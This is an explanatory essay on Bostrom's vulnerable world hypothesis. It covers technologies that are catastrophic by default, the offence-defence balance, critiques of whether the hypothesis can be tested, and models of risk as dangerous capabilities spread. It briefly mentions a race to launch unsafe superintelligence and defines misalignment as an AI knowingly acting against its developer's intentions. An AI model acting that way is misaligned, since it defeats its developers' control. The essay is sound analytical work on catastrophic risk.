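# Technologies that are catastrophic by default: harm without deliberate misuse, and the offence-defence balance

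## What it means for a technology to be catastrophic by default

A technology is catastrophic by default if developing and using it would probably end in catastrophe under present institutions, unless people took exceptional countermeasures. Such a catastrophe may have no culprit, although most thinking about dangerous technology looks for one, such as a terrorist, an aggressor state or a careless engineer. People could invent something for good reasons, compete over it, use it as intended and still cause a disaster. How likely that is depends partly on how the technology affects the offence-defence balance, the term students of war use for the ease of attack relative to defence.

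The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn. Each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention. Most of those drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (mixed, or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Nobody can put a ball back, because nobody can un-invent a thing. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

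The words "that invents it" narrow the claim a good deal. European ocean-going ships and weapons were ruinous for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, but those peoples had not invented them. The nearest cases of self-inflicted ruin that Bostrom finds are local. On one well-known account, for example, the people of Easter Island cut down their forests and then suffered environmental collapse.

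He also admits that the urn is a crude model. In its simple form, the colour of each ball is a complete surprise, whereas real researchers often have some idea what they are reaching for. He suggests imagining that a ball's texture gives a clue to its colour, that some balls are tied together so that drawing one pulls out others, and that many people are reaching in at once. No single person can then decide when the drawing stops.

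### Easy nukes

Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard and expensive to make. Bostrom imagines instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass.

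Szilard would want to keep this secret, but to persuade other physicists not to publish, he would have to tell them why, which would spread the knowledge. If he persuaded the US government to ban nuclear physics outside a few guarded laboratories, the physicists left idle would wonder what could be so dangerous. Some would work it out, and some of those would tell a colleague to show that they knew. Scientists abroad would make the same discovery independently.

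The authorities could then try to restrict the ingredients, but civilisation can hardly do without metal. They could ban the making of glass, but pieces of it would remain for a long time, and people would hide batteries. Meanwhile, extortionists, nihilists and people who were merely curious would destroy many cities. In the scenario that Bostrom calls optimistic, the survivors abandon the cities and live without electricity or glass, under informers, police raids and on-the-spot executions. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can assemble a bomb. The knowledge survives, and the next civilisation could use it after rediscovering how to make sheet glass.

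The institutions in this story are no worse than the real ones of the 1930s and 1940s, and Szilard behaves about as well as he did in reality. Bostrom changes one fact of physics, which nobody could have known in advance.

### The hypothesis and its terms

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that the urn holds at least one black ball. Bostrom's more exact version is that continued technological development will at some point yield capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition".

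The semi-anarchic default condition is his name for the present world order, and he gives it three features:

- Limited preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even where more than 99 per cent of the population strongly disapproves of the act. Murder is against the law and still happens.
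- Limited global governance. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, least of all where vital national security interests are at stake.
- Diverse motives. Many actors pursue money, power, status, comfort or convenience. A few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" to mean the absence of a government above states. Bostrom's "semi-anarchic default condition" also covers the inability of even a well-run state to fully control what individuals do. He treats both as matters of degree.

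Bostrom also stipulates that devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in global GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. Today, 15 per cent of the population is more than a billion people, and that share is more than double the share killed by both world wars and the Spanish flu combined. He compares the economic threshold with the Great Depression, which by the estimates he cites cut world GDP by no more than about 15 per cent, with most of the loss recovered a few years later. He sketches a version of the hypothesis that sets the threshold at human extinction, but he chose the lower one because he wants to know when the default outcome would be bad enough to justify drastic changes in how people govern themselves, and a catastrophe well short of extinction would be bad enough.

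"Technology" is also wider than it sounds. It covers machines, but also scientific ideas, institutional designs, organisational techniques and ideologies.

A vulnerability can be temporary. The easy-nukes world becomes vulnerable when someone discovers how to make a bomb using glass, and stops being vulnerable if protection against nuclear blasts becomes affordable or people lose the ability to make the bombs. Otherwise it stays vulnerable permanently. Even so, it might avoid devastation if people change the default condition in time, which Bostrom calls stabilising the world. He does not quantify "extremely likely" or "sufficiently", and critics dispute whether this kind of default outcome is defined clearly enough to test.

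### Four types of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts the ways a world could be vulnerable into four types, with somewhat unhelpful numbers.

A Type-1 vulnerability exists when mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The model case is easy nukes. Whether a technology qualifies depends on both how easy it is to use and how destructive it is. If a semi-skilled team of five needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, terrorism would get much worse, but most cities would probably survive, and the world might not qualify as vulnerable. If the same team could spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom would expect civilisation to last only a few years. Where each act destroys only one city, the argument depends on many people being willing to act. He finds it plausible that more than one person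 in a million is both apocalyptic and impossible to deter. In a world of eight billion, that is over 8,000 people, far more than it would take to ruin the major cities.

In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors, usually states, can cause devastation and have incentives to act in ways that cause or risk it. Bostrom's illustration is a "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union each had a reasonably secure second-strike capability, meaning that either could retaliate after a surprise nuclear attack, in the American case largely thanks to submarines. If submarines had been easy to track, one nuclear blast could wreck other weapons over a much wider radius, and nobody could detect a missile launch in time to respond, the side that fired first would have come through fairly well, or thought it would, and the other would have been destroyed. Either government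 would then have had reason to strike if it suspected that the other was about to, even if neither wanted a war.

In a Type-2b vulnerability, very many actors have incentives to do something slightly damaging, and the damage adds up to devastation that no single actor need be able to cause. Bostrom's illustration is "worse global warming", in which the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, so that ordinary driving, heating and farming warm the planet by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of about three. The chemicals that thinned the ozone layer are a real but much milder case. Bostrom also imagines a private act that saves each person some fraction of a year's income but devastates civilisation if half the world does it. He guesses that a saving of under 1 per cent might be enough to tempt half the world. If people became twice as altruistic and held out until 2 per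 cent, that would help only in the narrow range of cases where the saving falls between the two figures.

A Type-0 vulnerability is a hidden hazard in a new technology. People use the technology after ordinary scrutiny, expecting it to be safe, and by bad luck it devastates civilisation. The usual example is a particle-physics experiment that converts the Earth into an exotic form of matter.

Bostrom uses another altered history to show that Type-0 differs from the category of accidents. Suppose the scientists of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, had calculated a 1 per cent chance that the first nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth, and that settling the question would take ten more years of study. They would surely have wanted everyone to wait, but they would also have feared that Germany was not waiting, and they might well have gone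 ahead with the test. If the test had then ignited the atmosphere, nobody would have intended it.

Bostrom nevertheless classifies this disaster as Type-2a, because rivalry with Germany drove the scientists on and the harm they did was to impose a gamble on everyone else. He reserves Type-0 for cases where the main actors would have gone ahead even if they had been well coordinated, because they honestly believed that the benefits outweighed the costs. If the scientists would have gone ahead without the rivalry, the fault would have been in what they knew.

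The test is useful but hard to apply, because it depends on what people would have decided in a situation they were never in. Bostrom concedes that even the particle-physics case may not clearly pass, because officials who fund accelerators may care more about curiosity and less about safety than taxpayers do, and nations build accelerators partly for prestige. Real disasters will often be a mixture of types. The distinction still matters in practice. Better risk assessment can help with a Type-0 hazard, provided that less careful users do not quickly follow the first careful one. With a Type-2a hazard, one actor's caution may achieve little, because a less cautious rival can take the lead. Bostrom's present-day example is a race to build machine superintelligence, in which the leading developer might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone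 willing to take a greater risk.

### Misuse, accident and structure

A second way of classifying technological risk comes from writing about artificial intelligence, though it applies more widely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, observed that analysts usually divided the dangers into misuse and accidents. Misuse covers people using a technology unethically, most clearly when they act from malice. Accidents cover systems behaving in ways nobody intended, such as a self-driving car misreading the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that both categories direct attention to the last step in a causal chain that is often much longer.

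They proposed adding a structural perspective, which looks at how a technology changes people's circumstances and incentives, and how those incentives shape the way people use it. Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Its interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent reading, this helped to cause and widen a war that the powers entered largely for defensive reasons. Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered, but if this reading is right, they contributed to a catastrophe while working as their builders intended.

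Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish structural risks from misuse and accidents by asking what would have happened if one person had behaved differently. In a case of pure misuse or pure accident, a less malicious user or a more careful engineer could have reduced the risk substantially. A structural risk would have stayed about the same, because someone else would soon have done the same thing. They compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than who set it off.

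Incentives can also contribute to what looks like a simple malfunction. When an Uber self-driving car killed a person in early 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared an over-sensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

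*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an online essay written with the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, argues that the crash was both an accident and a structural failure. It treats structure as a lens for examining any risk, so it makes little sense to ask what share of all risk is "structural". One commenter objected to calling the crash simply an accident, because the engineers had very probably realised they were making the car less safe. The discussion under the essay also brought up a finer scale from law, which runs from intent through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to true accident. Only true accident comes close to matching a Type-0 vulnerability.

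Later authors have often treated the lens as a list of categories. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which concerns artificial general intelligence, lists structural risks alongside misuse, misalignment (an AI system knowingly acting against its developer's intentions) and mistakes. It counts a harm as structural only if no change to one person's behaviour, or to one system's alignment or safety controls, would have prevented it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) divides risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, according to who is mainly responsible. It reports that many of the more than 1,600 AI risks on record do not fit cleanly into any one class, as one would expect if the lens view is right.

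Bostrom's types do not correspond to the three perspectives either. For each type, the table shows what happens at the last step and what the surrounding structure contributes.

| Type | Last step before the harm | Contribution of structure |
|---|---|---|
| Type-0 | An accident: users misjudge a hidden hazard | Little, by definition, since coordinated actors would also have gone ahead |
| Type-1 | Misuse by someone in the apocalyptic residual | The capability has spread to so many people that stopping one of them changes little |
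| Type-2a | A deliberate attack, or an accident after a knowing gamble | Fear of striking second or of falling behind a rival |
| Type-2b | Ordinary use, working as intended | Each user keeps the gain and shares the damage with everyone |

Type-1 is a borderline case of harm without deliberate misuse. The scientists who published the discovery and the shops that sold the batteries meant no harm, but the person who used the weapon did. Type-1 still passes the avalanche test for structure, because police who arrest one plotter in the easy-nukes world have thousands more to catch. Type-0 and Type-2b are clearly harm without deliberate misuse. So is most of Type-2a, if one accepts that a government which attacks because it expects to be attacked is responding to its situation and not simply misusing a weapon.

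### The offence-defence balance

The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and of defending against attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, stress that the balance is always specific to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors, so the same invention can favour the attacker in one contest and the defender in another. The political scientist Van Evera uses "offence dominant" to mean that attack is easier than usual, rather than easier than defence, because conquering is almost never easier than defending.

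Many scholars think that an offence-defence balance favouring attack worsens the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe. Garfinkel and Dafoe distinguish this balance from the advantage of moving first. Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario depends mainly on that advantage. His "easy nukes" scenario is closer to a problem of balance, because an attack would cost almost nothing and no city could afford a defence.

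### Leaving the default condition

Bostrom considers four ways to make the world safe if it is vulnerable, and thinks two of them weak. One is to stop inventing. A complete halt would be hardly realistic and would itself be a catastrophe, though he favours slowing the most dangerous lines of work and speeding up protective ones. The other is to change what people want, which would do little against Type-1 threats. Nobody knows whether a future black ball would need one willing destroyer or thousands, so he reckons that halving the apocalyptic residual might lower the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent.

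That leaves the two gaps in government. Closing the first would take preventive policing good enough to stop almost anyone who begins to prepare an act of mass destruction. Bostrom illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software interprets the feed in real time, and officers investigate whatever seems suspicious. He calculates that covering the whole world would cost about 140 dollars per person per year, which is less than 1 per cent of world GDP.

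Closing the second gap would take global governance strong enough to make states cooperate even when their vital interests conflict. Type-2a vulnerabilities need this most, because policing inside a country does not restrain the government that runs it. Bostrom also notes that the bloodiest wars between states relied on the kind of administrative power that surveillance would increase. Worse global warming would also require global governance, because some states would leave the costly emissions cuts to others. A pathogen that could kill billions from one release would require both remedies, since a single state that declined to watch its citizens would endanger all the others.

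Neither remedy helps much with Type-0. By definition, the main actors in a Type-0 case would proceed even if they were well coordinated, so a world government could make the same mistake in good faith.

Bostrom acknowledges that his remedies carry risks, since universal surveillance could help a despot stay in power for good and a world government would be a single point of failure. But waiting for a clear warning is also risky, because such a system would take years to build, while a dangerous laboratory result might spread within days. He considers building the system early and leaving it idle, and grants that this means accepting some risk of what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism".

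He does not decide whether the trade is worth making. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks the available evidence makes it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He thinks the hypothesis supports stronger policing and global governance roughly in proportion to how likely it is to be true, but he gives no figure for that likelihood.

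## Whether a default outcome can be defined and tested

Estimating how likely the vulnerable world hypothesis is requires knowing what would make it true. Bostrom words it carefully but does not quantify several of its terms. Depending on the values a reader chooses for them, the hypothesis can be almost trivial or very hard to satisfy.

### Ambiguities in the definition

Bostrom sets no limit on when civilisation acquires the dangerous capabilities ("at some point" could mean next year or in ten thousand years) or on how long devastation may take to follow. This is a serious gap because, over a long enough period, almost any persistent danger makes devastation "extremely likely". If a technology carries a constant 1 per cent chance of devastation each year, the chance that it happens at least once passes 95 per cent after about 300 years. At 0.1 per cent a year, that takes about 3,000 years.

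Bostrom does not put a number on "extremely likely" either, and the history of nuclear weapons shows why this matters. He cites a 2013 estimate that the United States and the Soviet Union had a less than 50 per cent chance of avoiding nuclear war. Other scholars, among them Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, hold that the probability of such a war was always very low. Even if the pessimistic estimate is right, a chance of war slightly above 50 per cent is hardly "extremely likely". The Cold War could therefore have been very dangerous without making the world vulnerable in Bostrom's sense.

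The harm threshold is the best specified part, though it is cruder than it looks. The death of everyone in Europe, about 9 per cent of the world's population, would fall below the 15 per cent mark. A reader could still count it, because Bostrom's phrase is "at least as bad as", but that would require the kind of value judgement the numbers were meant to replace.

The default condition is the hardest term to define, because institutions adapt all the time. Bostrom partly credits treaties and anti-proliferation efforts with limiting nuclear weapons to nine states, and he notes that the Montreal Protocol dealt successfully with ozone depletion. Neither gave the world a reliable way of solving coordination problems in general, so by his description the world remained in the default condition. If a similar treaty prevented a future black ball from causing catastrophe, one could say either that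 civilisation had left the default condition or that the technology was never a black ball. Bostrom's informal statement of the hypothesis refers to "historically unprecedented degrees" of policing or governance, which favours the second reading, but his formal statement refers only to leaving the default condition "sufficiently".

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis could be circular. He says that the changes a civilisation needs to make depend on the vulnerability, so somebody could look at any civilisation that survived and conclude that it must have changed enough. The only way to prevent this is to say beforehand which changes count.

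Bostrom holds that a state has already left one dimension of the default condition if it builds a very effective system of preventive policing, even if it only keeps the system on standby. He also thinks that states are gaining the power to monitor their citizens anyway, and that convenience alone might bring society most of the way to full surveillance. Business as usual could therefore close one of the two gaps in government without anyone planning it. If closing that gap were enough, the hypothesis could be true and no catastrophe would follow.

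The opening condition, that technological development continues, is also ambiguous. The astronomer Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that Bostrom tacitly assumes that nobody steers development, which puts some of the anarchy into the premise. Tabarrok (2022), in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, argues that wide and fast progress can lower the risk of drawing a black ball. If he is right, two worlds could both meet the condition but face quite different risks, depending on how fast and broad their progress was.

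### Why the general claim is hard to refute

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that at least one possible technology would be catastrophic by default. Finding such a technology would confirm the hypothesis, but no number of failed searches would refute it, because the range of possible technologies has no known limit. If civilisation flourished for another thousand years, a defender could reply that the technology had not yet been discovered, that institutions had changed enough, that development had slowed, or that people had been lucky.

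The vulnerable world hypothesis is hard to confirm too, as the physicist Nielsen (2023) points out in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. If somebody invented a cheap device that wiped everyone out, that would show only that the catastrophe happened, whereas the hypothesis requires that it was very likely to happen. The question is also most useful to ask before any such test. Nielsen concludes that the hypothesis is not empirically testable in the usual sense, although evidence can still make it more or less plausible.

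A standard calculation with the urn shows that a good record proves little. Suppose someone initially treats every possible share of black balls as equally likely, then draws *n* harmless balls at random. The chance that the next *m* are all harmless is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). After 1,000 harmless draws, this is about 50 per cent for the next 1,000 and 10 per cent for the next 9,000. The chance keeps falling towards zero as *m* grows, so on these assumptions a black ball is almost certain to turn up eventually.

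This conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumptions, however. A person who starts by giving some weight to an urn with no black balls must raise that weight with each harmless draw, and their estimate of the chance of never drawing a black ball cannot fall to zero. No run of harmless inventions can settle which starting point was right, and survivors would see a harmless record in either case.

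That leaves judgement, which Nielsen thinks depends heavily on a person's training. An economist and a security expert have different intuitions about what is physically possible and what people can defend against. Expertise can also mislead. Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff of the US armed forces at the end of the Second World War, had taught physics and chemistry. Speaking "as an expert in explosives", he said that the atomic bomb would never go off.

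Nielsen proposes an opposite view, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to attain capabilities that make its extinction nearly inevitable, even in the default condition. He deliberately avoids defining it as the denial of Bostrom's claim, because a world in which some invention brought a 40 per cent chance of devastation would fit that denial without being friendly. He treats the two hypotheses as positions on a continuum. They also use different thresholds, Bostrom's being devastation and Nielsen's extinction, so a world that was very likely to lose a quarter of its people but very unlikely to lose everyone would satisfy both.

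Nielsen now thinks that the existence of "recipes for ruin", his name for simple and almost ungovernable ways of causing catastrophe, depends on accidents of history as well as on physics and how advanced a civilisation is. He once assumed that only the last two mattered. Whether a given molecule can start a pandemic, for example, depends on the immune systems exposed to it, and fire is much less dangerous to people who have fire-retardant materials, fire engines and building laws. This makes testing even harder, because an assessor who wants to know whether a technology is ruinous has to describe everything else that exists alongside it.

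Nielsen illustrates the point with an imaginary planet that has a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains with a thin inert coating. Nothing burns there in ordinary conditions. But if someone made a little oxygen and a strong enough spark, the grains might catch fire, and burning magnesium breaks down carbon dioxide and releases more oxygen. The fire could then spread across all the sand. The inhabitants would find the idea absurd until they understood a good deal of chemistry, and then starting the fire would be trivial. Nielsen says he has only roughly checked the chemistry.

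More specific claims are easier to refute. Glass, metal and a battery do not make a nuclear bomb, so the "easy nukes" claim is false in the actual world. Researchers could in principle estimate the size of the apocalyptic residual. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is moving the world towards "easy nukes". Such a trend would show up as a fall in the money and skill needed to do a given amount of damage.

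Nielsen roughly estimates that the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost about 50,000 dollars as wholesale electricity, while an American B83 bomb costs about 8,000 dollars per kilotonne, including research and testing. The main barrier to building nuclear weapons is fissile material, evidently not energy, and it is possible to determine whether that barrier is getting lower.

### With deliberate attack removed

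Bostrom's default condition includes people who want destruction, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", so part of the danger he describes comes from them. He does not work out what danger would remain without them. The analysis that follows is inferred from his definitions and is not his own.

If nobody ever attacked anyone, but competition, ignorance and the desire for money or convenience stayed the same, Type-0 and Type-2b vulnerabilities would be unaffected, because neither requires anyone to intend harm. For example, a curious chemist could still set fire to Nielsen's planet.

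How much of Type-2a remains depends on how strictly one applies the rule. If it excludes only the apocalyptic residual, almost all of Type-2a remains, because a "safe first strike" tempts leaders with ordinary motives. If it excludes every deliberate attack, including one launched out of fear, the first strike is excluded too, leaving only knowing gambles such as a bomb test that might ignite the atmosphere. This class is smaller, but a single gamble could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

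Removing attackers matters most in Type-1 cases. Suppose *N* people or groups have access to the technology, and each has a yearly chance *m* of using it to attack and *a* of causing comparable harm by accident. The expected number of disasters per year is about *N*(*m* + *a*). Without attackers it is *Na*, so the technology remains catastrophic only if accidents alone are frequent enough.

*N* may fall as well, because people with no hostile purpose may have no reason to handle the technology. Few would build a nuclear bomb out of glass and metal for its own sake, and each accident would destroy one city, whereas Bostrom's scenario needs hundreds destroyed. "Easy nukes" would therefore probably no longer threaten civilisation. A pathogen still could, because laboratories might keep it to develop vaccines and a single escape might kill billions.

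*On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues against Bostrom that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. This is a fair objection to his "easy nukes" scenario, although he can reply that one person in a million would be enough. The objection is much weaker against the pathogen scenario, and it doesn't apply to Type-0 or Type-2b vulnerabilities, which don't require anyone to intend a catastrophe.

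In a note, Bostrom describes Type-0 as the limiting case of Type-1 in which the number of ill-intentioned actors is zero. The two still differ, because users of a Type-0 technology don't know about the hazard. A Type-1 technology without attackers is a known danger that many people have access to, so they can take precautions, which lowers *a*.

Nielsen observes in his notes that dangerous weapons usually come from a search guided by understanding, because there are far too many possible arrangements of matter to find them by blind trial. If nobody were looking for weapons, fewer people would find them. But scientists also search out of curiosity, and Nielsen admits that these puzzles attract him too. He quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson on "the glitter of nuclear weapons", which Dyson called irresistible to a scientist.

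### A form that could fail a test

A claim about a default outcome can be tested if it has roughly this form: if a technology reaches level *L* while institutions stay within limits *I*, then harm of at least *H* will occur within *T* years with probability of at least *p*. Whoever makes the claim has to set all five terms before looking at the evidence. The table sets them for the pathogen, using invented numbers to show the method.

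| Element | Bostrom's version | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Technology level | "A set of capabilities" | 100 laboratories hold a pathogen that could kill on the scale below after one escape |
| Institutions | Semi-anarchic default condition | National safety rules as of 2026, which governments may tighten after accidents, but no international inspectors with power to close a laboratory |
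| Horizon | "At some point" | 50 years after the hundredth laboratory obtains the pathogen |
| Harm | 15 per cent of people dead, or world GDP more than halved for over a decade | 15 per cent of people dead |
| Probability | "Extremely likely" | At least 90 per cent, with no deliberate release |

If devastating escapes happen independently and at a constant rate *r* per laboratory per year, the chance of at least one in *T* years is 1 − e^(−*NrT*), where *N* is now the number of laboratories. For that chance to reach 90 per cent, *NrT* must be about 2.3. With 100 laboratories and 50 years, that means about one devastating escape per 2,200 laboratory-years. The rate *r* is the frequency of all escapes multiplied by the share that spread out of control. Investigators can use work on less dangerous organisms to estimate how often escapes happen, without waiting 50 years. The share that spread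 is harder to estimate because nobody has observed this pathogen outside a laboratory.

If the evidence pointed to one devastating escape per 20,000 laboratory-years, the chance of at least one over 50 years would be about 22 per cent, and the claim would be false on a strict reading of "extremely likely". A 22 per cent chance of losing more than a billion people would still be an excellent reason to shut the laboratories. A technology can therefore be far from safe without being catastrophic by default.

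The limits on institutions are the weakest part of such a test. Governments would probably make reforms after a first bad escape, and a forecaster whose predicted disaster never came could always say that the reforms had prevented it. Writing the limits down lets others check whether the reforms went further than the claim allowed.

### Critics and replies

Ćirković mainly objects to Bostrom's urn metaphor. He thinks it must always be possible to map technology, because inventors build new technologies out of existing or neighbouring ones, developing, testing and improving them in steps they can explain. The map need not include every detail, just as a good car mechanic can understand how a car works without knowing all of its tens of thousands of parts. Ćirković wants researchers to draw a "tech tree" of possible inventions, identify the catastrophic ones (Bostrom's "black balls") and leave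 them undeveloped. He complains that the policing and governance Bostrom proposes would begin only after a dangerous technology has appeared.

Such a map would make the claim much easier to test, because it would replace one claim about all future inventions with a list of claims about particular ones. But it is unclear whether anyone could draw it. Ćirković himself acknowledges that a technology nobody has predicted probably has only weak links to present knowledge. He responds by listing experts who wrongly declared things impossible, such as Auguste Comte on the chemistry of distant stars, and he places the burden of proof on the sceptic. He concedes that this does not show that the problem can be solved. One could as easily list confident forecasts that failed.

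Bostrom could reply that his modified urn already allows for clues to a ball's colour. He could add that a map of the black balls protects nobody unless people act on it, and that in the default condition some of them would have reasons not to. The most serious problem is that a good map would be dangerous to publish. Bostrom warns in a note that risk assessment can increase risk by spreading hazardous information. Foresight helped to bring about nuclear weapons, for example. Ćirković recalls that when Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, he was drawing on a 1914 novel in which H. G. Wells predicted nuclear war.

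Manheim argues in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020) that the world could be vulnerable even if the urn held no black ball, because white and grey balls might bring civilisation down as they accumulate. As technologies come to depend on one another, he argues, the whole system becomes more fragile, until a shock big enough to cause complete collapse is close to certain. For example, a farm once needed a family, a blacksmith and draught animals, and could borrow from its neighbours. A modern farm may need satellites, chip factories and remote servers, and the same failure can hit many farms at once.

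His simplest model is a system that stops if any one of its components fails. If component *i* fails independently with probability *F*ᵢ, the system fails with probability 1 − ∏(1 − *F*ᵢ). With ten components that each have a 1 per cent chance of failing, the system has about a 10 per cent chance of failing, and with a hundred it has a 63 per cent chance. As components are added, the probability of system failure approaches 1 unless the failure rates of new components shrink fast enough for the sum of all the rates to stay finite, and no single component is certain to fail.

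Manheim's hypothesis has no time limit either, but he does state assumptions whose failure would refute it:

- At least one critical system, such as agriculture or communications, goes on becoming more efficient and less resilient.
- Economic growth does not produce such abundance that resilience becomes cheap.
- Engineers continue to find it hard to see weaknesses in advance.

Computer networks survive constant component failures, so they look like a counterexample. Manheim answers that engineers design networks to withstand the faults they expect, which leaves the networks vulnerable to other faults.

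This argument involves no attacker, so it is a purer case of harm without misuse than most of Bostrom's. It seems to be a form of his Type-2b, since many firms each gain by running with a little less slack. But his remedies suit it poorly, because better policing would not fix a supply chain that nobody understands.

Other critics study international security. Sears (2020), in *Existential security*, agrees that human-made threats to civilisation are a matter of security, but argues that policy based on national security could make them worse. If so, the default condition includes present institutions that add to the danger, as well as a lack of governance. Sears proposes a framework that aims to secure humankind's survival through mutual restraint and resilience. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, develops a similar approach for nuclear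 weapons and concludes that humanity is already in an emergency.

In *Existential security*, a commentary on Sears with the same main title, Hobson and Corry (2023) doubt that anyone can scale up the idea of security so easily. A threat is close and has an identifiable cause, which is why people accept emergency measures against it. A risk is a condition that might allow harm later. Governments that treat risks as threats may have no natural point at which to stop those measures, and Hobson and Corry regard Bostrom's worldwide surveillance as the most dramatic sign of where that leads. They also distrust "humanity" as the thing to protect, because the word obscures how unequally people cause and suffer extreme risks, and because a global security elite could pursue its own interests in humanity's name.

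None of this is evidence about what the urn contains, but it makes testing more pressing, because if the hypothesis can't be refuted, no evidence could end the emergency. Bostrom defends his case for surveillance by saying it is only as strong as the hypothesis is likely. Ćirković agrees with him and accuses Hobson and Corry of misunderstanding Bostrom. But the general hypothesis is too loosely specified to be given a probability, and without one there is no way to judge what response would be proportionate.

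Ćirković argues that totalitarian rule radicalises people, so surveillance that led to totalitarianism would enlarge the apocalyptic residual it was meant to contain. Bostrom similarly says in a note that leaders empowered by surveillance might be more prone to foolish decisions that increase Type-0 vulnerabilities.

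## Models of risk as dangerous capabilities spread and economies grow

The laboratory example above multiplied the number of laboratories by the rate at which each lets a devastating pathogen escape. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, the physician Sotos (2018) applied the same idea to a whole civilisation. He wanted to know how long technical civilisations last, because a short lifetime might explain why astronomers have found no others. His model also shows how fast risk builds up as more people acquire a dangerous capability.

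### The survival formula

Suppose that *E* people, groups or states each control a means of ending civilisation, and that each has the same probability *P* of triggering it in any given year. One of them gets through a year without doing so with probability 1 − *P*. If they act independently, the chance that all of them get through *y* years, and that civilisation survives, is

(1 − *P*)^(*Ey*)

Setting this to one half and solving for *y* gives a median survival time of ln(0.5) / (*E* ln(1 − *P*)). When *P* is small, ln(1 − *P*) is almost exactly −*P*, so the median is about 0.7/(*E* × *P*).

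The median depends only on the product of *E* and *P*, so having ten times as many actors shortens it exactly as much as making each actor ten times more likely to trigger the disaster. Sotos puts *E* at about 2 today, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. For the median to be at least 1,000 years, *P* must then be no more than about 0.00035 for each of them. With 180,000 actors, *P* would have to be below about one in 260 million.

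Sotos defines *P* as the sum of all the reasons an actor might trigger the technology, "intended or not", so it covers more than terrorism. His list includes ineptitude and designs that do not fail safe, as well as greed and hate. As with the laboratories, one can therefore set the deliberate part of *P* to zero and keep the accidental part.

To estimate *E*, Sotos searched PubMed, a database of medical and biological research, for work on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. He found about 1.56 million author names, of which 179,765 appeared on five or more publications. If *E* is 180,000 and each of these people has a one in ten million chance per year of accidentally ending civilisation, the median survival time is about 39 years. At one in a billion, it is about 3,900 years. Planners should also look beyond the median, because the chance of disaster reaches 1 per cent much earlier, after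 about seven months in the first case and 56 years in the second.

Even the higher of these two accident rates implies a disaster only every 56 years on average, so ten years without one would be unsurprising at either rate. Researchers couldn't tell the two rates apart by waiting, and would again have to start from the rates of smaller accidents.

### How far the assumptions hold

Publishing five papers on genetic techniques does little to show that someone could end civilisation. Sotos concedes that far fewer people engineer organisms, and his definition of *E* requires the ability to deliver a weapon as well as make it. Only people who handle a dangerous organism count towards the risk of accidents. If there were 1,000 of them, an accident rate of one in ten million per person per year would give civilisation a median lifetime of 7,000 years.

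The formula also treats every trigger as fatal. In Cooper's (2013) model, which Sotos set out to generalise, each release kills only part of the population. As Sotos describes it, Cooper started with a population of ten billion, growing by 2 per cent a year, and gave each person a one in ten million chance per year of releasing an agent that kills half the population on average. He defined extinction as fewer than 4,000 people left, and found that it took 8,000 years on average.

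Cooper's 8,000 years can't be compared directly with a few decades, because the two figures measure different things. On those inputs, people would initially release agents at a rate of about 1,000 a year, and the median wait for the first would be about six hours. By Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent dead, civilisation would probably be devastated on the first day. Most of the 8,000 years must therefore be the life of a small remnant. A population growing at 2 per cent a year doubles in 35 years, so it can recover from one halving every 35 years, and at Cooper's odds a population of roughly 300,000 would be halved about that often.

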